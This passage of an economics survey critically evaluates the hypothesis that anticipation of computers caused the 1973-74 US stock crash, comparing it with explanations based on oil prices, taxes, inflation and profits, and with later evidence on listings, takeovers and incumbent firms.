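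(1 − 0.96¹²) / 0.04 = 9.7

which is a fall of 61%. The missing 15.3 is what the orange trees would be worth if anyone could trade them, even before counting any extra output that they bring.

The model's 61% fall is strikingly close to the actual one, but it is the most the model can produce with these numbers. It assumes that the shares listed in 1972 would be worth nothing from 1985. Hobijn and Jovanovic acknowledge that this does not fit the facts, because firms listed in 1972 still made up about half the market's value in 1998.

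If the old firms lose only a fraction of their dividends, the price falls by that fraction of 61%. The table shows the value of the old shares, in years of their original dividend, when investors expect the dividends to disappear in year 12 and when they expect them to halve.

| | Dividends disappear | Dividends halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 25 | 25 |
| Day of the news | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| Six years later | 5.4 | 15.2 |
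| Eleven years later | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| After the entrants list | 0 | 12.5 |

Halving gives a crash of 31%, about half the actual fall. In the paper's example of partial obsolescence, entrants harm incumbents by drawing away an input that both need. Suppose this input is labour, labour receives two-thirds of income, and the orange crop is as large as the apple crop. Half the workers then move to oranges, the apple trees' dividends fall by 37%, and the market falls by 23% when the news arrives.

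The model also struggles to match the years after the crash. It comes close to the size of the crash if investors expected the old firms to become worthless, but then their shares should have kept falling until they were worth a single year's dividend in 1984. Instead, the ratio of market capitalisation to GDP stayed near 45% for a decade. If investors expected dividends to halve, the model fits that flat decade better but predicts too small a crash.

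Investors in 1973 may have feared that incumbents had little chance of adapting, which could have made the fall larger than hindsight would justify. Jovanovic thinks that large firms did manage to adapt after the early 1980s. But this defence gives up the model's assumption that the market correctly expects incumbents to go on doing business as usual. It would also be hard to test, because any fall that was too large could be attributed to fears that did not come true.

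### Which sectors fell furthest

If computers caused the crash, shares should have fallen most in the sectors that went on to use computers most. The hypothesis also implies a surge of new listings, takeovers and exits, which came mainly in the 1980s, but the comparison between sectors tests the cause of the crash directly. Hobijn and Jovanovic compared the fall in share values in four broad sectors between 1972 and 1974 with the proportion of each sector's equipment that was information technology. In an appendix they repeated the comparison with firms' long-term debt added to the value of their shares, because lenders as well as shareholders have a claim on a firm's profits.

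| Sector | IT share of equipment owned | IT share of equipment bought, 1974-96 | Fall in shares | Fall in shares plus debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 17.9% | 33.9% | 44.7% | 33.8% |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 38.5% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 18.5% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 41.5% | 30.0% | 49.5% | 20.3% |
| Services | 42.4% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 43.2% |

Shares fell further in sectors that owned more IT, as the hypothesis predicts. But the comparison covers only four sectors, and most of the pattern comes from services. Transport, communications and utilities owned more than twice as much IT as manufacturing, relative to their other equipment, yet their shares fell by almost the same amount.

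The result also depends on how exposure to IT is measured. Manufacturing was the most exposed sector by IT's share of the equipment that firms bought, yet its stocks fell least. Hobijn and Jovanovic prefer IT's share of the equipment that firms owned, which reflects how much firms used computers in production, because it fits the theory much better. Choosing a measure because it gives the predicted result weakens the test. Hobijn and Jovanovic also say that purchases more closely measure the cost of adopting computers, and that cost arguably should have hurt incumbents.

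Including debt changes how the sectors rank by lost value. Borrowing magnifies a fall in share prices, as it did for the utility holding companies of the 1920s. Utilities and financial firms usually borrow heavily, so part of the fall in their shares may reflect their debt rather than any threat from computers. With debt included, manufacturing, which owned the least IT, lost more than finance or the combined transport, communications and utilities sector. Hobijn and Jovanovic judge their results with and without debt to be qualitatively similar, which holds for services but is hard to accept for the other three sectors.

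The figures that include debt also have faults. They cover only firms that were still in the accounting database in the 1980s, so they omit any that failed or were sold in the 1970s. They also use the book value of debt, which doesn't change when rising interest rates reduce the market value of old bonds, so they understate the losses of heavily indebted firms. The figures with and without debt probably err in opposite directions, and the link between IT and the crash is clear in only one of them.

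In both versions, shares fell steeply in every sector. Manufacturing owned the least IT by a wide margin, yet its shares lost nearly 45% of their value. Computers may explain why services did so much worse, but differences between sectors cannot explain the part of the fall that all sectors shared.

### Computers against oil

The other obvious suspect was oil, whose price rose steeply between October and December 1973. Hobijn and Jovanovic doubted it from the start, partly because the large price rise of 1979 left market capitalisation relative to GDP unmoved. They also thought that oil was too small a part of firms' costs to do much damage. To test the two explanations against each other, they divided the market into 52 narrower sectors and estimated how far each sector's fall depended on

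- IT's share of its equipment in 1996
- the oil and gas used, directly or through suppliers, in each $100 of its output in 1972
- its output growth in 1973-74, to allow for the recession
- the share of its 1998 market value that belonged to firms already listed in 1972

The coefficient on the logarithm of IT share is 7.68, so a sector with twice the IT share fell by about 5 percentage points more, as expected. Its t-statistic is 2.59, and anything beyond about 2 in either direction counts as statistically significant. Oil's coefficient is −6.66, so sectors that used more oil fell less, which is the opposite of what the oil explanation predicts. Its t-statistic is −1.75, which is not quite significant. Adding an indicator for makers of durable goods, whose sales swing most in a recession, hardly changes these results, and oil's coefficient becomes −5.86.

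IT has a real but modest effect in these data. The IT share in services was 2.4 times that in manufacturing, which by this estimate should have made services fall about 7 points further, but the actual gap was 27 points. A sector's IT share alone accounts for 12% of the variation in falls across the 52 sectors, and all four variables together account for 31%. When Hobijn and Jovanovic repeat the test with debt included, IT is significant only if they leave oil out, and then only at the looser 10% level. If they keep oil in, oil becomes significant, still with the wrong sign.

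Expensive oil may have hurt share prices even though its estimated effect has the wrong sign. Oil companies use more crude oil per dollar of output than anyone else, and those that owned wells gained when its price rose, so they may have pulled the estimate in that direction. A comparison between sectors also cannot detect anything that hurt them all equally. If higher oil prices lowered every sector's shares by making investors fear inflation, a long recession or higher interest rates, the regression would not have attributed that fall to oil. The results are good evidence against the narrow claim that shares fell because firms' fuel bills went up.

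Share prices fell further in 1972-74 in sectors where newcomers held more of the value in 1998, which Hobijn and Jovanovic take as support for their account. But if a sector's old firms crashed and never fully recovered, they would hold a smaller part of its value in 1998 whatever had caused the crash. The model also implies that old firms should have lost the most ground in the sectors that adopted the most IT, but across the 52 sectors the correlation between the two is almost zero (−0.05). Hobijn and Jovanovic suggest that deregulation obscures the relationship because it also let newcomers in, as when MCI and Sprint challenged AT&T's telephone monopoly.

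### What households and banks did

Good news about the future should also raise household spending, since people who expect higher incomes can save less now. Falling share prices normally reduce spending, because shareholders feel poorer. A rise in spending during the crash would therefore be some evidence that the market was reacting to good news rather than bad.

Hobijn and Jovanovic find some evidence in consumption data that people expected computers to raise their incomes. Personal consumption rose from 61.5% of GDP in 1973 to 63% in 1974, and kept rising fairly steadily until they wrote in 2000. By then the personal saving rate, which had been at a thirty-year high in 1973, was negative. They also cite the economist Jonathan Parker's finding that consumption rose most among the youngest generations, who had the most to gain if computers were going to raise wages in the 1990s.

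The rise in consumption's share of GDP in 1974 is weak evidence, because that was a recession year. Households usually cut their spending by less than their incomes fall, so the share tends to rise in a recession whatever people expect. The timing is also a problem. If households had been hearing good news since 1968, they should not have been saving at the highest rate in thirty years by 1973. If they had foreseen the whole gain in 1973, they should have raised their spending soon afterwards, not gradually over the next quarter century. The slow rise fits better with people slowly learning about computers or finding it easier to borrow.

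The prediction does not strictly follow from the model either. The apple economy has no imports and no way to run down its capital, so people cannot consume more before the oranges arrive. Hobijn and Jovanovic acknowledge this and rely instead on ordinary reasoning about households.

Their remaining evidence comes from bank lending. If entrepreneurs were building the computer industry in firms not yet listed on the stock market, some of the money should have come from banks. Total loans rose in 1973, and from 1960 to 1998 loans and share values tended to move in opposite directions around their trends, with a correlation of −0.29. But firms that cannot sell shares at a good price often borrow instead, so lending to established companies could have risen in 1973 whatever made share prices fall. The totals do not separate loans to established companies from loans to new firms.

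## Other explanations of the 1973-74 fall

The number of trees in the apple-tree model is fixed, so bad news about their future can only lower their price. In a real economy, firms decide whether to replace worn-out machines, and households decide how much to save to pay for them. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, added these decisions to a model and checked whether good news could lower share prices without the model also predicting things that did not happen.

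### Good news when people can save and invest

In Peralta-Alva's model, households choose how much to consume and save, taking all future years into account. Firms can use an old technology or, once it exists, a better one, and each technology needs its own kind of capital. A newly made good can become either consumption or capital, but nobody can turn installed capital back into consumption or move it to the other technology.

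Tobin's q normally equals one in this economy. Nobody pays more than 1 for an installed machine when a new one costs 1 to build, and an installed machine can't be worth less than 1 while firms are still building more of the same kind. The formula is

q = 1 − μ / p

where p is the price of consumption goods and μ is what firms would gain if they could turn one unit of capital back into consumption. As long as firms invest anything at all, μ is zero. So q falls below one only when firms have more of some kind of capital than they want and have stopped investing in it.

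Peralta-Alva first tested Hobijn and Jovanovic's version of the good-news hypothesis, in which people learn of a better technology years before it arrives. For q to stay low during the wait, firms would have to stop investing. The capital stock would then shrink by about 5% a year, or 40% between 1974 and 1984, but it actually grew by 27%. In the simulations, households invest less after the news but don't stop, because all consumption has to come from the old technology until the new one arrives. The news therefore leaves q at one.

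The two models disagree because quantities can adjust in only one of them. In the other, apple trees lose value in 1973 because there will be just as many of them when the oranges arrive. If their owners could plant fewer in the meantime, the remaining trees would be scarcer and would still be worth what they cost to plant.

A technology that arrives without warning can lower q. Peralta-Alva assumed that this happened in 1974 and made the new technology 50% more productive than the old to match the observed fall. Firms then have no reason to invest in old capital, and its price drops. But the new technology starts with no capital, so the first machines earn very high returns and households save much more to build them. In the model, investment jumps by 57% as a share of output and stays high for fifteen years. Consumption falls by 12% as a share of output and then grows strongly. Output grows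 faster than its 2% trend until 1990. The model therefore predicts a strong expansion at a time when the US economy was slowing down.

Changing the model's details does not remove the problem. If new capital is costly or slow to install, the investment boom is milder, but the new technology is less attractive and q falls less. The more closely the model matches the data on output, consumption and investment, the smaller the crash it predicts. Peralta-Alva also assumes that capital can never move between technologies, which favors the hypothesis because q would not fall at all if firms could convert old machines freely.

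Some of the missing investment could have gone into intangible capital such as knowledge and training, which the national accounts of the time mostly left out. Peralta-Alva replies that several economists found that intangible capital either collapsed or barely changed in the mid-1970s. This reply is weaker than it looks because one of those economists, Robert Hall, calculated capital from the market value of firms. In Hall's figures, a crash in share prices is therefore a collapse in intangible capital, whatever caused the crash.

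### The saving rate

Laitner and Stolyarov (2003), in *Technological Change and the Stock Market*, also used a model with capital, but explained the low q of 1974-84 without any change in total investment. They argue that share prices reflect firms' knowledge as well as their physical capital, which is why q is usually above one. The arrival of the microprocessor made much of the old knowledge and capital obsolete. Share prices fell at once to reflect the loss, but the national accounts still counted the old machines, so q fell below one.

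Peralta-Alva attributes the difference to one assumption. In Laitner and Stolyarov's model, households save a fixed fraction of their income. A great investment opportunity therefore cannot set off an investment boom, and the model avoids the prediction that the data contradict. Peralta-Alva also objects that the model's new technology raises productivity only once. Growth should then have been fastest just after the technology arrived and declined steadily afterwards, but this did not happen in the US.

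A fixed saving rate describes the 1970s better than the one Peralta-Alva's model calculates, since investment did not surge. But it fits poorly with the good-news hypothesis, which assumes that shareholders marked down shares in 1973 because of profits the companies would lose in, say, 1985. People who look that far ahead should also notice how much they could earn by saving. Perhaps a small group of informed investors set share prices while most households knew nothing about microprocessors, a case Peralta-Alva's model cannot represent because it has only one type of household. Even then, wealthy investors do much of a country's saving, so investment should have risen somewhat.

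Consumption is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because its supporters can read either a rise or a fall as evidence for it, depending on which model they use. Hobijn and Jovanovic took the rise in consumption in 1974 as a sign that households expected to be richer. In Peralta-Alva's model of a sudden arrival, households consume a smaller share of output at first because they are building the new capital.

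*Technological Change, the Labor Market and the Stock Market* (Manuelli 2000) offers another way to reconcile good news about technology with a recession. In its model, people partly anticipate a new technology. They expect existing firms to earn less once it arrives, so these firms' market value and the wages they pay fall in advance, while investment drops and unemployment rises. That resembles 1974 and 1975 much more closely than a boom does. But Boldrin and Peralta-Alva find that investment was very high in the mid-1970s, when share prices were low. Manuelli's model therefore predicts too little investment, while Peralta-Alva's, in which the technology arrives suddenly, predicts too much.

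### Adding a slowdown

Peralta-Alva's own solution is to add a productivity slowdown. Total factor productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, grew only about a third as fast between 1973 and 1989 as between 1948 and 1973. The economist Dale Jorgenson traced the slowdown to industries outside information technology. Peralta-Alva therefore models two surprises in 1974, the arrival of a better technology and much slower improvement in the old methods.

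This version fits the economy well. The slowdown holds back output, offsetting the boom that the new technology would otherwise cause, and investment and consumption stay within the range actually observed. In the model, Tobin's q falls by 20%. Peralta-Alva chose the model's parameters to match output, investment, consumption and productivity rather than share prices, so the 20% fall is a prediction.

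The model's 20% fall is also only two-fifths of the actual fall of 50%, although Peralta-Alva describes it as almost half. In the model, q starts to recover straight after the shock, but the real q stagnated for a decade. Some of the 20% also comes from old methods failing to keep improving, which is bad news, so good news alone would account for a fall of less than 20% in an economy that behaved like the actual one.

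### Lost monopoly profits

The firms in Peralta-Alva's model face perfect competition, so they have no monopoly profits to lose. The model therefore does not rule out another version of the good-news hypothesis, in which investors expected entrants to take customers from incumbents and force them to charge less, even if the incumbents' machines remained useful.

Peralta-Alva gives three reasons to doubt this. Industrial concentration, which measures how much of an industry the largest firms control, should have fallen as entrants moved in, but studies of 1974 to 1984 found it steady or rising. The market value of firms listed before 1972 began to recover relative to their sales around 1986, which should not have happened if entrants had permanently taken their profits. When entrants' operating profits rose relative to their sales, incumbents' profits did not fall.

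Only the second of these is reasonably strong evidence, and it mainly shows that incumbents did better than the hypothesis predicts. It is not good evidence of what investors feared in 1973. Concentration up to 1984 is a weak test because in Hobijn and Jovanovic's account the entrants arrive in about 1985. Profits are also a weak test, because a boom raises them for entrants and incumbents together and can hide what one group takes from the other.

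Peralta-Alva also reports that every broad industry group (those with two-digit codes) lost at least 30% of its market value between 1972 and 1974. Computers did not threaten all these industries equally, so a fall this general suggests a cause that affected the whole market. It is evidence against explanations based on monopoly profits or obsolete machines, unless investors could not yet tell which industries computers would disrupt.

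### Energy costs and energy-saving machines

Real energy prices rose by 80% between 1973 and 1974. Hobijn and Jovanovic found that sectors using more oil did not fall further, but their regression could not show how much expensive energy should have hurt firms in general. Wei (2000) calculated this in *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model*. In this model, capital is "putty" before a firm installs it, when the firm can choose a machine that uses more or less energy and labour, and "clay" afterwards, when the mix is fixed.

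Suppose a machine produces goods worth 100 a year using labour that costs 60 and energy that costs 5, which leaves a profit of 35. If energy prices rise by 80%, the energy bill rises to 9 and the profit falls to 31, a drop of about 11%. But expensive energy also makes labour less valuable to firms, so wages fall. If they fall by 5%, the wage bill is 57 and the profit is 34, only about 3% below the original 35.

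Wei's results follow the same pattern. With wages held constant, the rise in energy prices lowers the market value of installed machines by 10%. When wages can adjust, the value falls by only 2.2%, compared with the 40% that firms actually lost by Wei's measure. Real wages did fall in 1974, by about as much as the model predicts, so the direct cost of energy explains very little of the crash.

Expensive energy could have lowered stock prices more by changing which machines firms wanted. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, modelled firms that respond to expensive energy by adopting energy-saving technology. These firms stop investing in their old machines, which they cannot convert, and the value of those machines falls. In the model, this accounts for a third of the fall in q. Adding the government's subsidies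 for investment in energy-saving equipment raises the share to more than half. Subsidies lower the value of old machines because buyers compare them with new ones. If the government pays a tenth of the price of a new machine that costs 100, nobody will pay more than 90 for an equally good old one.

The mechanism is the same as in Peralta-Alva's account of computers, but here the technology arrives because of bad news, so the model does not have to explain why there was no boom. It also fits Hobijn and Jovanovic's finding about heavy users of oil. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva found that a sector's fall in value did depend on how much it cut its energy use after the crisis, as we would expect if the damage came from replacing machines rather than from fuel bills. But investors in 1974 would have had to guess the size of those cuts.

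Fuel costs are also a doubtful explanation because the steep oil price rise of 1979 brought no similar crash, as Hobijn and Jovanovic pointed out. Obsolescence is consistent with this, because by 1979 investors had already marked down the old machines and firms had spent several years buying more efficient ones.

### Taxes, profits and inflation

Taxes on dividends reduce what shareholders receive, so they can lower share prices even if firms are as productive as before. *Taxes, Regulations, and the Value of U.S. and U.K. Corporations* (McGrattan and Prescott, 2005) attributes the large swings in share values relative to GDP between 1960 and 2001 mainly to changes in taxes and regulation, and finds that the same theory works for Britain. Peralta-Alva reads their figures as explaining about half of the 1974 collapse.

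In McGrattan and Prescott's model, a firm's market value is proportional to the replacement cost of its capital, and the proportion depends only on current tax law. Capital that costs $100 to replace is worth $60 on the stock market if shareholders keep 60 cents after tax of every dollar paid out, and $50 if they keep 50 cents. McGrattan and Prescott compared two settled states of the economy and assumed that corporate capital was constant in the mid-1970s. Bian's doctoral dissertation (2005) traced the path between those states and included the actual growth in capital. That growth almost exactly offset the effect of the tax change, leaving almost no predicted fall between 1974 and 1980.

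Boldrin and Peralta-Alva also found little role for dividend taxes, even when they assumed that every tax change surprised shareholders, who then expected it to be permanent. They found profits a more likely explanation. Shareholders' income, which they define as what remains of corporate output after wages, taxes and investment, fell by 40% as a share of that output between 1966 and 1971 and stayed low until the early 1980s. Share prices tended to move after this measure rather than before it.

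Boldrin and Peralta-Alva then assumed that investors forecast future income from its recent past, giving each year 65% as much weight as the year after it, so that more than half the weight falls on the latest two years. With a discount rate of 7%, this rule roughly reproduces the size of the rise in the 1960s, the fall and stagnation of the 1970s and the later recovery. Some of the fit arises because they chose the weights that brought the predictions closest to actual prices. The predicted turning points are also a few years off, and such a gradual rule cannot easily explain why so much of the fall came within two years. Still, profits began to decline five years before Intel advertised a microprocessor, and investors who expected the decline to continue would have marked shares down without thinking about computers.

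Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn proposed in *Inflation, Rational Valuation and the Market* (1979) that investors had made mistakes about inflation, which reached about 11% in 1974. One mistake was to value firms' profits using the interest rate on bonds. A firm that earns 5 a year after inflation is worth 100 at a real discount rate of 5%. If inflation is 5%, bonds will pay roughly 10%, and an investor who uses that rate will value the firm at only 50. This is too low because the firm's profits should rise with other prices, while the bond's interest payments stay fixed.

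The other mistake concerned debt. A firm that owes 50 at 10% interest pays 5 a year and subtracts all of it from its reported profit. But 5% inflation reduces the real value of the debt by 2.5 a year, a gain to shareholders that reported profit leaves out. Modigliani and Cohn concluded that these two mistakes had left the S&P 500 at about half its proper level at the end of 1977.

This explanation can account for the size of the fall. It can also account for a fall across every industry, which explanations based on particular machines struggle to do. It fits the long stagnation too, because share prices recovered only after inflation had come down in the 1980s. But inflation was higher in 1980 than in 1974, and the market did not fall much further relative to GDP. The explanation also requires professional investors to repeat a simple mistake for about a decade, although anyone who noticed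 it could have bought shares at half their value.

### How older firms fared

A claim about incumbents should also hold for individual firms. Jovanovic and Rousseau took the regression they had run on 56 firms in the 1890s and repeated it for the computer era with many more firms. The share-price changes start in 1970, and they measure exposure by IT's share of the capital in a firm's sector in 2001. As before, the coefficient on age multiplied by exposure should be negative if the new technology hurt old firms in exposed sectors most.

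| Period | Firms | Coefficient on IT share (t-statistic) | Coefficient on age × IT share (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971-75 | 2,218 | −3.497 (−7.60) | 0.047 (2.22) |
| 1971-80 | 1,814 | −2.266 (−3.37) | 0.043 (1.14) |
| 1971-85 | 1,367 | −1.035 (−1.20) | −0.016 (−0.39) |
| 1971-90 | 981 | −0.602 (−0.46) | −0.122 (−2.09) |
| 1971-95 | 843 | 2.719 (1.88) | −0.106 (−1.76) |

The coefficient on IT share for 1971-75 is good evidence for part of the hypothesis. Among newly listed firms, those in sectors with an IT share ten percentage points higher had share prices about 30% lower by 1975. This result is based on more than two thousand firms and agrees with Hobijn and Jovanovic's comparison of sectors.

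However, the coefficient on the product has the wrong sign and is statistically significant. For a firm listed for forty years, the same ten points went with a price only about 15% lower. Old firms in exposed sectors therefore held up better than young ones, although computers should have hurt old firms most. Small firms also lost ground to large ones between 1969 and 1974, which Jovanovic and Rousseau did not expect at the start of a new technological era. An ordinary flight from risk would produce both patterns, since young and small firms are usually riskier.

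The estimate clearly has the predicted sign only when the period extends to 1990. By then, an IT share ten percentage points higher was associated with a price about 6% lower for a newly listed firm and about 42% lower for a firm listed for forty years. The result for 1995 is similar but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These later results are fragile. Well under half of the original firms remain in the last two samples, and firms that failed or were taken over are missing, which could bias the estimates in either direction. The regression for 1990 explains only 0.6% of the variation in price changes. Even if the age effect is real, it appeared too late to support the good-news hypothesis. If investors had foreseen in 1973 which firms would lose, they would have marked those firms down then, and the gap would have opened at that time rather than after 1985.

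Computers still plausibly explain part of the fall. Shares fell further in the sectors that later relied on computers, and obsolete capital can explain a fall of perhaps a fifth if old methods were also stagnating. The estimated effect of energy prices cannot simply be added to that figure, because a machine that expensive oil has already made worthless has no value left to lose to computers. Much of the fall was common to all industries, and low profits and inflation explain that part more easily than expectations about microprocessors do.

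## 1975 to 1995: new listings, takeovers and incumbents that adapted

US market capitalisation climbed from about 45% of GDP in the mid-1980s to 132% by 1996. If computers had doomed the firms listed before the crash, as the good-news hypothesis holds, new firms should have supplied most of that rise. Hobijn and Jovanovic found that the firms in the Chicago share database in 1972 lost more than half their value relative to GDP within a few years and never fully regained it. Jovanovic attributes less than a fifth of the rise in market capitalisation between 1981 and 1996 to companies already trading on the major exchanges in 1968.

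### How far the old firms recovered

The old firms did better than these findings suggest. In 1972 they made up 82.5% of a market worth slightly more than GDP, so their value was about 83% of GDP. They still made up about half the market in 1998. If their share was much the same in 1996, they were worth about 66% of GDP that year, or four-fifths of the 1972 figure. But GDP had roughly doubled after inflation, so in real terms the old firms were worth perhaps 60% more than before the crash. Their value had grown more slowly than the economy, but they had not become worthless, as the apple trees must in Hobijn and Jovanovic's model for it to produce a 61% crash.

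Because old firms usually lose ground to new ones anyway, Hobijn and Jovanovic compared the 1972 firms with two earlier generations at the same age.

| Firms listed in | Share of the market that year | Share 26 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 55% | about 50% |
| 1960 | 72% | about 50% |
| 1972 | 82.5% | about 50% |

The 1972 firms lost the most, as the hypothesis predicts. However, only the 1948 firms are a clean comparison, because their 26 years ended in 1974. The 1960 firms' 26 years ran to 1986 and included the first wave of computer entrants. The version of the data that includes debt is more useful, because it shows that firms listed in 1961 and firms listed in 1972 both began to lose share steeply in about 1976, at the ages of 15 and 4. Ageing is unlikely to be the reason, since the two groups began to decline at the same time despite their different ages.

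Computers are one possible reason, and easier access to the stock market is another. Hobijn and Jovanovic point out that Nasdaq and computerised trading made it cheaper for small firms to list, but they argue that this should have raised market capitalisation in the 1970s, when it was falling. That is a fair objection to cheaper listing as an explanation for the crash, though cheaper listing could still explain much of the incumbents' later loss of share.

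The losses also varied by sector. By 1998 the firms of 1972 still held 80% of the value of manufacturing shares and about 60% in finance and in transport, communications and utilities, but only 22% in services. Services had also fallen furthest in the crash, so Hobijn and Jovanovic think the same firms failed to recover. But official statistics count software as a service, so Microsoft's value is counted in this sector whether or not it took customers from the service firms of 1972. Some of the 78% held by newcomers therefore came from a new industry and is not evidence that old service firms became obsolete.

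Because of takeovers, the old firms' share of the market also understates what their shareholders received, probably by more in the 1980s than in earlier decades. When the buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts bought RJR Nabisco for $24.5 billion in cash and debt in 1989, the company's value left the stock market, but its shareholders had been paid. The Chicago database does not record who bought 3,168 firms that disappeared through mergers or exchanges of shares, and Hobijn and Jovanovic could trace the buyers of only 1,075.

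### Entrants and how long they lasted

Intel and Microsoft, the two best-known entrants of the computer era, took very different lengths of time to list. Intel was founded in 1968 and listed three years later, in October 1971, just before it advertised its first microprocessor. Microsoft took eleven years, close to the twelve that Hobijn and Jovanovic's model assumes between news of the technology and the arrival of the entrants. Intel's early listing is a problem for the model, because the company that made the new technology was already listed in 1972 and so counts among the firms that the technology was supposed to harm.

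New listings and departures both increased after 1973. Companies listed in larger numbers in the 1980s than in the 1970s, though not much larger than in the 1960s. New incorporations, which Hobijn and Jovanovic consider a better measure of start-ups, peaked in the 1980s. Many of the entrants did not stay listed for long:

| Listed in | Merged or exchanged within ten years | Dropped or liquidated within ten years | Total gone |
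|---|---|---|---|
| 1945-55 | 5.6% | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| 1955-65 | 8.8% | 6.9% | 15.7% |
| 1965-75 | 7.3% | 10.7% | 18.0% |
| 1975-85 | 10.8% | 22.5% | 33.3% |
| 1985-95 | 15.4% | 18.8% | 34.1% |

Exchanges usually delist a firm because its value has fallen too low. Hobijn and Jovanovic interpret the rise in failures as a sign of the upheaval computers caused, and they attribute the rise in mergers partly to old firms buying small innovators to catch up.

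Some of the rise in failures probably comes from changes in the database's coverage. The total roughly doubles twice, around 1962 and 1972, when the database added exchanges with smaller and riskier firms. The share of market value that exchanges dropped each year was fairly constant after the war, so the additional failures were mostly tiny firms. The increase in mergers is harder to attribute to the database, because it continued after 1985, when coverage no longer changed.

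New listings cannot fully explain the recovery. If they alone had lifted the market's total value, share-price indexes would have stayed flat, but the S&P 500 rose severalfold between 1982 and 1996. Hobijn and Jovanovic accept this and say that entrants also did better after listing than investors had expected. If so, investors underestimated computers in 1973 and were still doing so in the 1980s.

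### Small firms against large firms

If large companies resisted computers, small ones should have overtaken them. Between 1974 and 1982 an index of small companies' shares rose 3.7-fold relative to the S&P 500, or nearly 18% a year. But the timing fits this explanation poorly, because Jovanovic and Rousseau found that small firms had lost ground between 1969 and 1974, when investors were supposedly learning about the microprocessor. Large firms did better again after the early 1980s, and by 1990 the ratio of the two indexes was back at its 1968 level, so an investor who chose small firms in 1968 would have gained nothing from the choice.

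The index also represents the computer entrants poorly. Until 1981 it tracked the smallest fifth of firms on the New York Stock Exchange, but most young technology firms traded on Nasdaq. It therefore tests whether small old firms adapted better than large old firms. Hobijn and Jovanovic expect that they did, because small firms have fewer layers of management and fewer outdated habits.

Much of the gain in small firms' shares after 1974 could simply be a rebound from a deep crash, since these shares tend to fall further in bad times and recover further afterwards. They lost ground to the S&P 500 by a factor of 2.6 between 1928 and 1931. They gained on it by a factor of 2.9 between 1941 and 1945, faster than in 1974-82, although no general-purpose technology arrived in 1941.

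Their later relative decline is better evidence about the large firms. Jovanovic suggests that large firms adapted because they feared takeover and began to pay managers in share options. He adds that the giants of 2000, including Microsoft, Cisco and Dell, were much younger than earlier ones. But none of these three was in the S&P 500 by 1990, so the index regained its lost ground in the 1980s mainly through companies that had long been large.

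### Takeovers as a slow correction

When a takeover could not clear the 40% hurdle that Hobijn and Jovanovic estimated, a badly run firm stayed inefficient until better rivals drove it out, which takes much longer than a takeover. They think this may be why the market took more than ten years to recover.

Mergers surged relative to GDP in 1980. A wave of hostile takeovers followed, and Jovanovic suspects that financiers developed the junk bonds that paid for them because large firms had become so cheap. Between 1950 and 1996, mergers tended to rise after large firms' shares had fallen relative to small firms' shares. This timing doesn't show why the shares fell, since low prices would attract buyers whatever the cause.

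Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, explain the timing with a model of two kinds of capital. The new kind is slightly more productive and always costs 1 to build. The old kind has a price q, which is below 1, and there are two ways to convert it. Its owner can close the firm and sell the assets for someone else to use, which the model calls exit. Or a firm that already uses the new technology can buy the old capital and convert it, which is a merger. Both ways become more expensive as more capital goes through them in a year, so firms continue until converting one more unit costs as much as the gain, 1 − q. With the costs that Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate, this gives

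exits = k₁ (1 − q) / 0.63

mergers = k₂ (1 − q) / 0.51

where k₁ is the amount of old capital and k₂ the amount of new capital.

Soon after the technology arrives, the economy might have 90 units of old capital and 10 of new. If q is 0.97, exits convert 4.3 units a year and mergers only 0.6, because few firms know the new technology well enough to buy others. When there are 50 units of each, with q unchanged, exits convert 2.4 units a year and mergers 2.9. Exits should therefore convert more capital at first and mergers more later, and both should stop when the old capital runs out.

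Exits came before mergers, on average, between 1970 and 2000. Weighted by the firms' market value, the average date was 1983 for exits and 1988 for mergers, compared with 1903 and 1910 in the electrical era. Other explanations fit this order equally well. The deep recession of the early 1980s would have closed weak firms, and the recovery and easy credit would then have encouraged mergers.

The simulation matches the sizes less well. Exits averaged 0.15% of market value a year in the computer era, compared with 1.4% in the simulation. Merger targets averaged 1.97%, close to the simulated 2.18%. During electrification, exits accounted for more market value than merger targets did. Jovanovic and Rousseau cannot explain the reversal, but they suggest that breaking up a firm's teams may have become more costly, or that a larger stock market made it easier to find a merger partner.

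The model also explains little of the crash that came before the mergers, because with its settings the new technology lowers the price of old capital by less than 4%. In the model, mergers mainly affect how quickly the economy converts its old capital. Converting all of it takes 15 years when mergers are possible and almost 47 years when they are not, but mergers raise long-run output by only 0.27%.

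The evidence that takeovers improved firms is fairly good, but the improvements were small. Among the studies that Jovanovic and Rousseau cite, one found that annual manager turnover rose from about 10% to 40% after a takeover, and another found that the productivity of the acquired plants rose by 2%. If profits are a third of a plant's output, producing 2% more with the same inputs raises profits by about 6%, far less than the 40% that Hobijn and Jovanovic say a takeover had to deliver. Buyers must have found other gains, such as tax savings from borrowing, or the required gain was smaller.

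The link between takeovers and computers is even weaker. RJR Nabisco, the most famous target, sold cigarettes and biscuits. But Hobijn and Jovanovic cite a study of buyouts that found the surplus staff mainly in management and office jobs, where computers replace people. In the late 1990s, sectors where IT's share of capital had grown most over the decade also had more takeovers, relative to their market value. The relationship is statistically significant, but it explains only 6% of the variation across 62 sectors.

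### Old firms that used computers well

Hobijn and Jovanovic's model assumes that incumbents go on doing business as usual, but many bought computers. Using eight years of data on more than a thousand US firms, Brynjolfsson and Yang estimated that each extra dollar of computers was associated with $5 to $20 of market value, more than for any other kind of capital.

If $1 of computers really goes with $10 of market value, firms probably also spent about $9 on software, training and new ways of working. The high valuation would then mostly reflect the cost of adapting, and investors' belief that the firms had spent the money well. Another possible explanation is that successful firms buy more computers. Brynjolfsson and Yang, working with Lorin Hitt, later found that the firms with the highest valuations combined computers with practices such as teams and wider authority for ordinary employees.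 That supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

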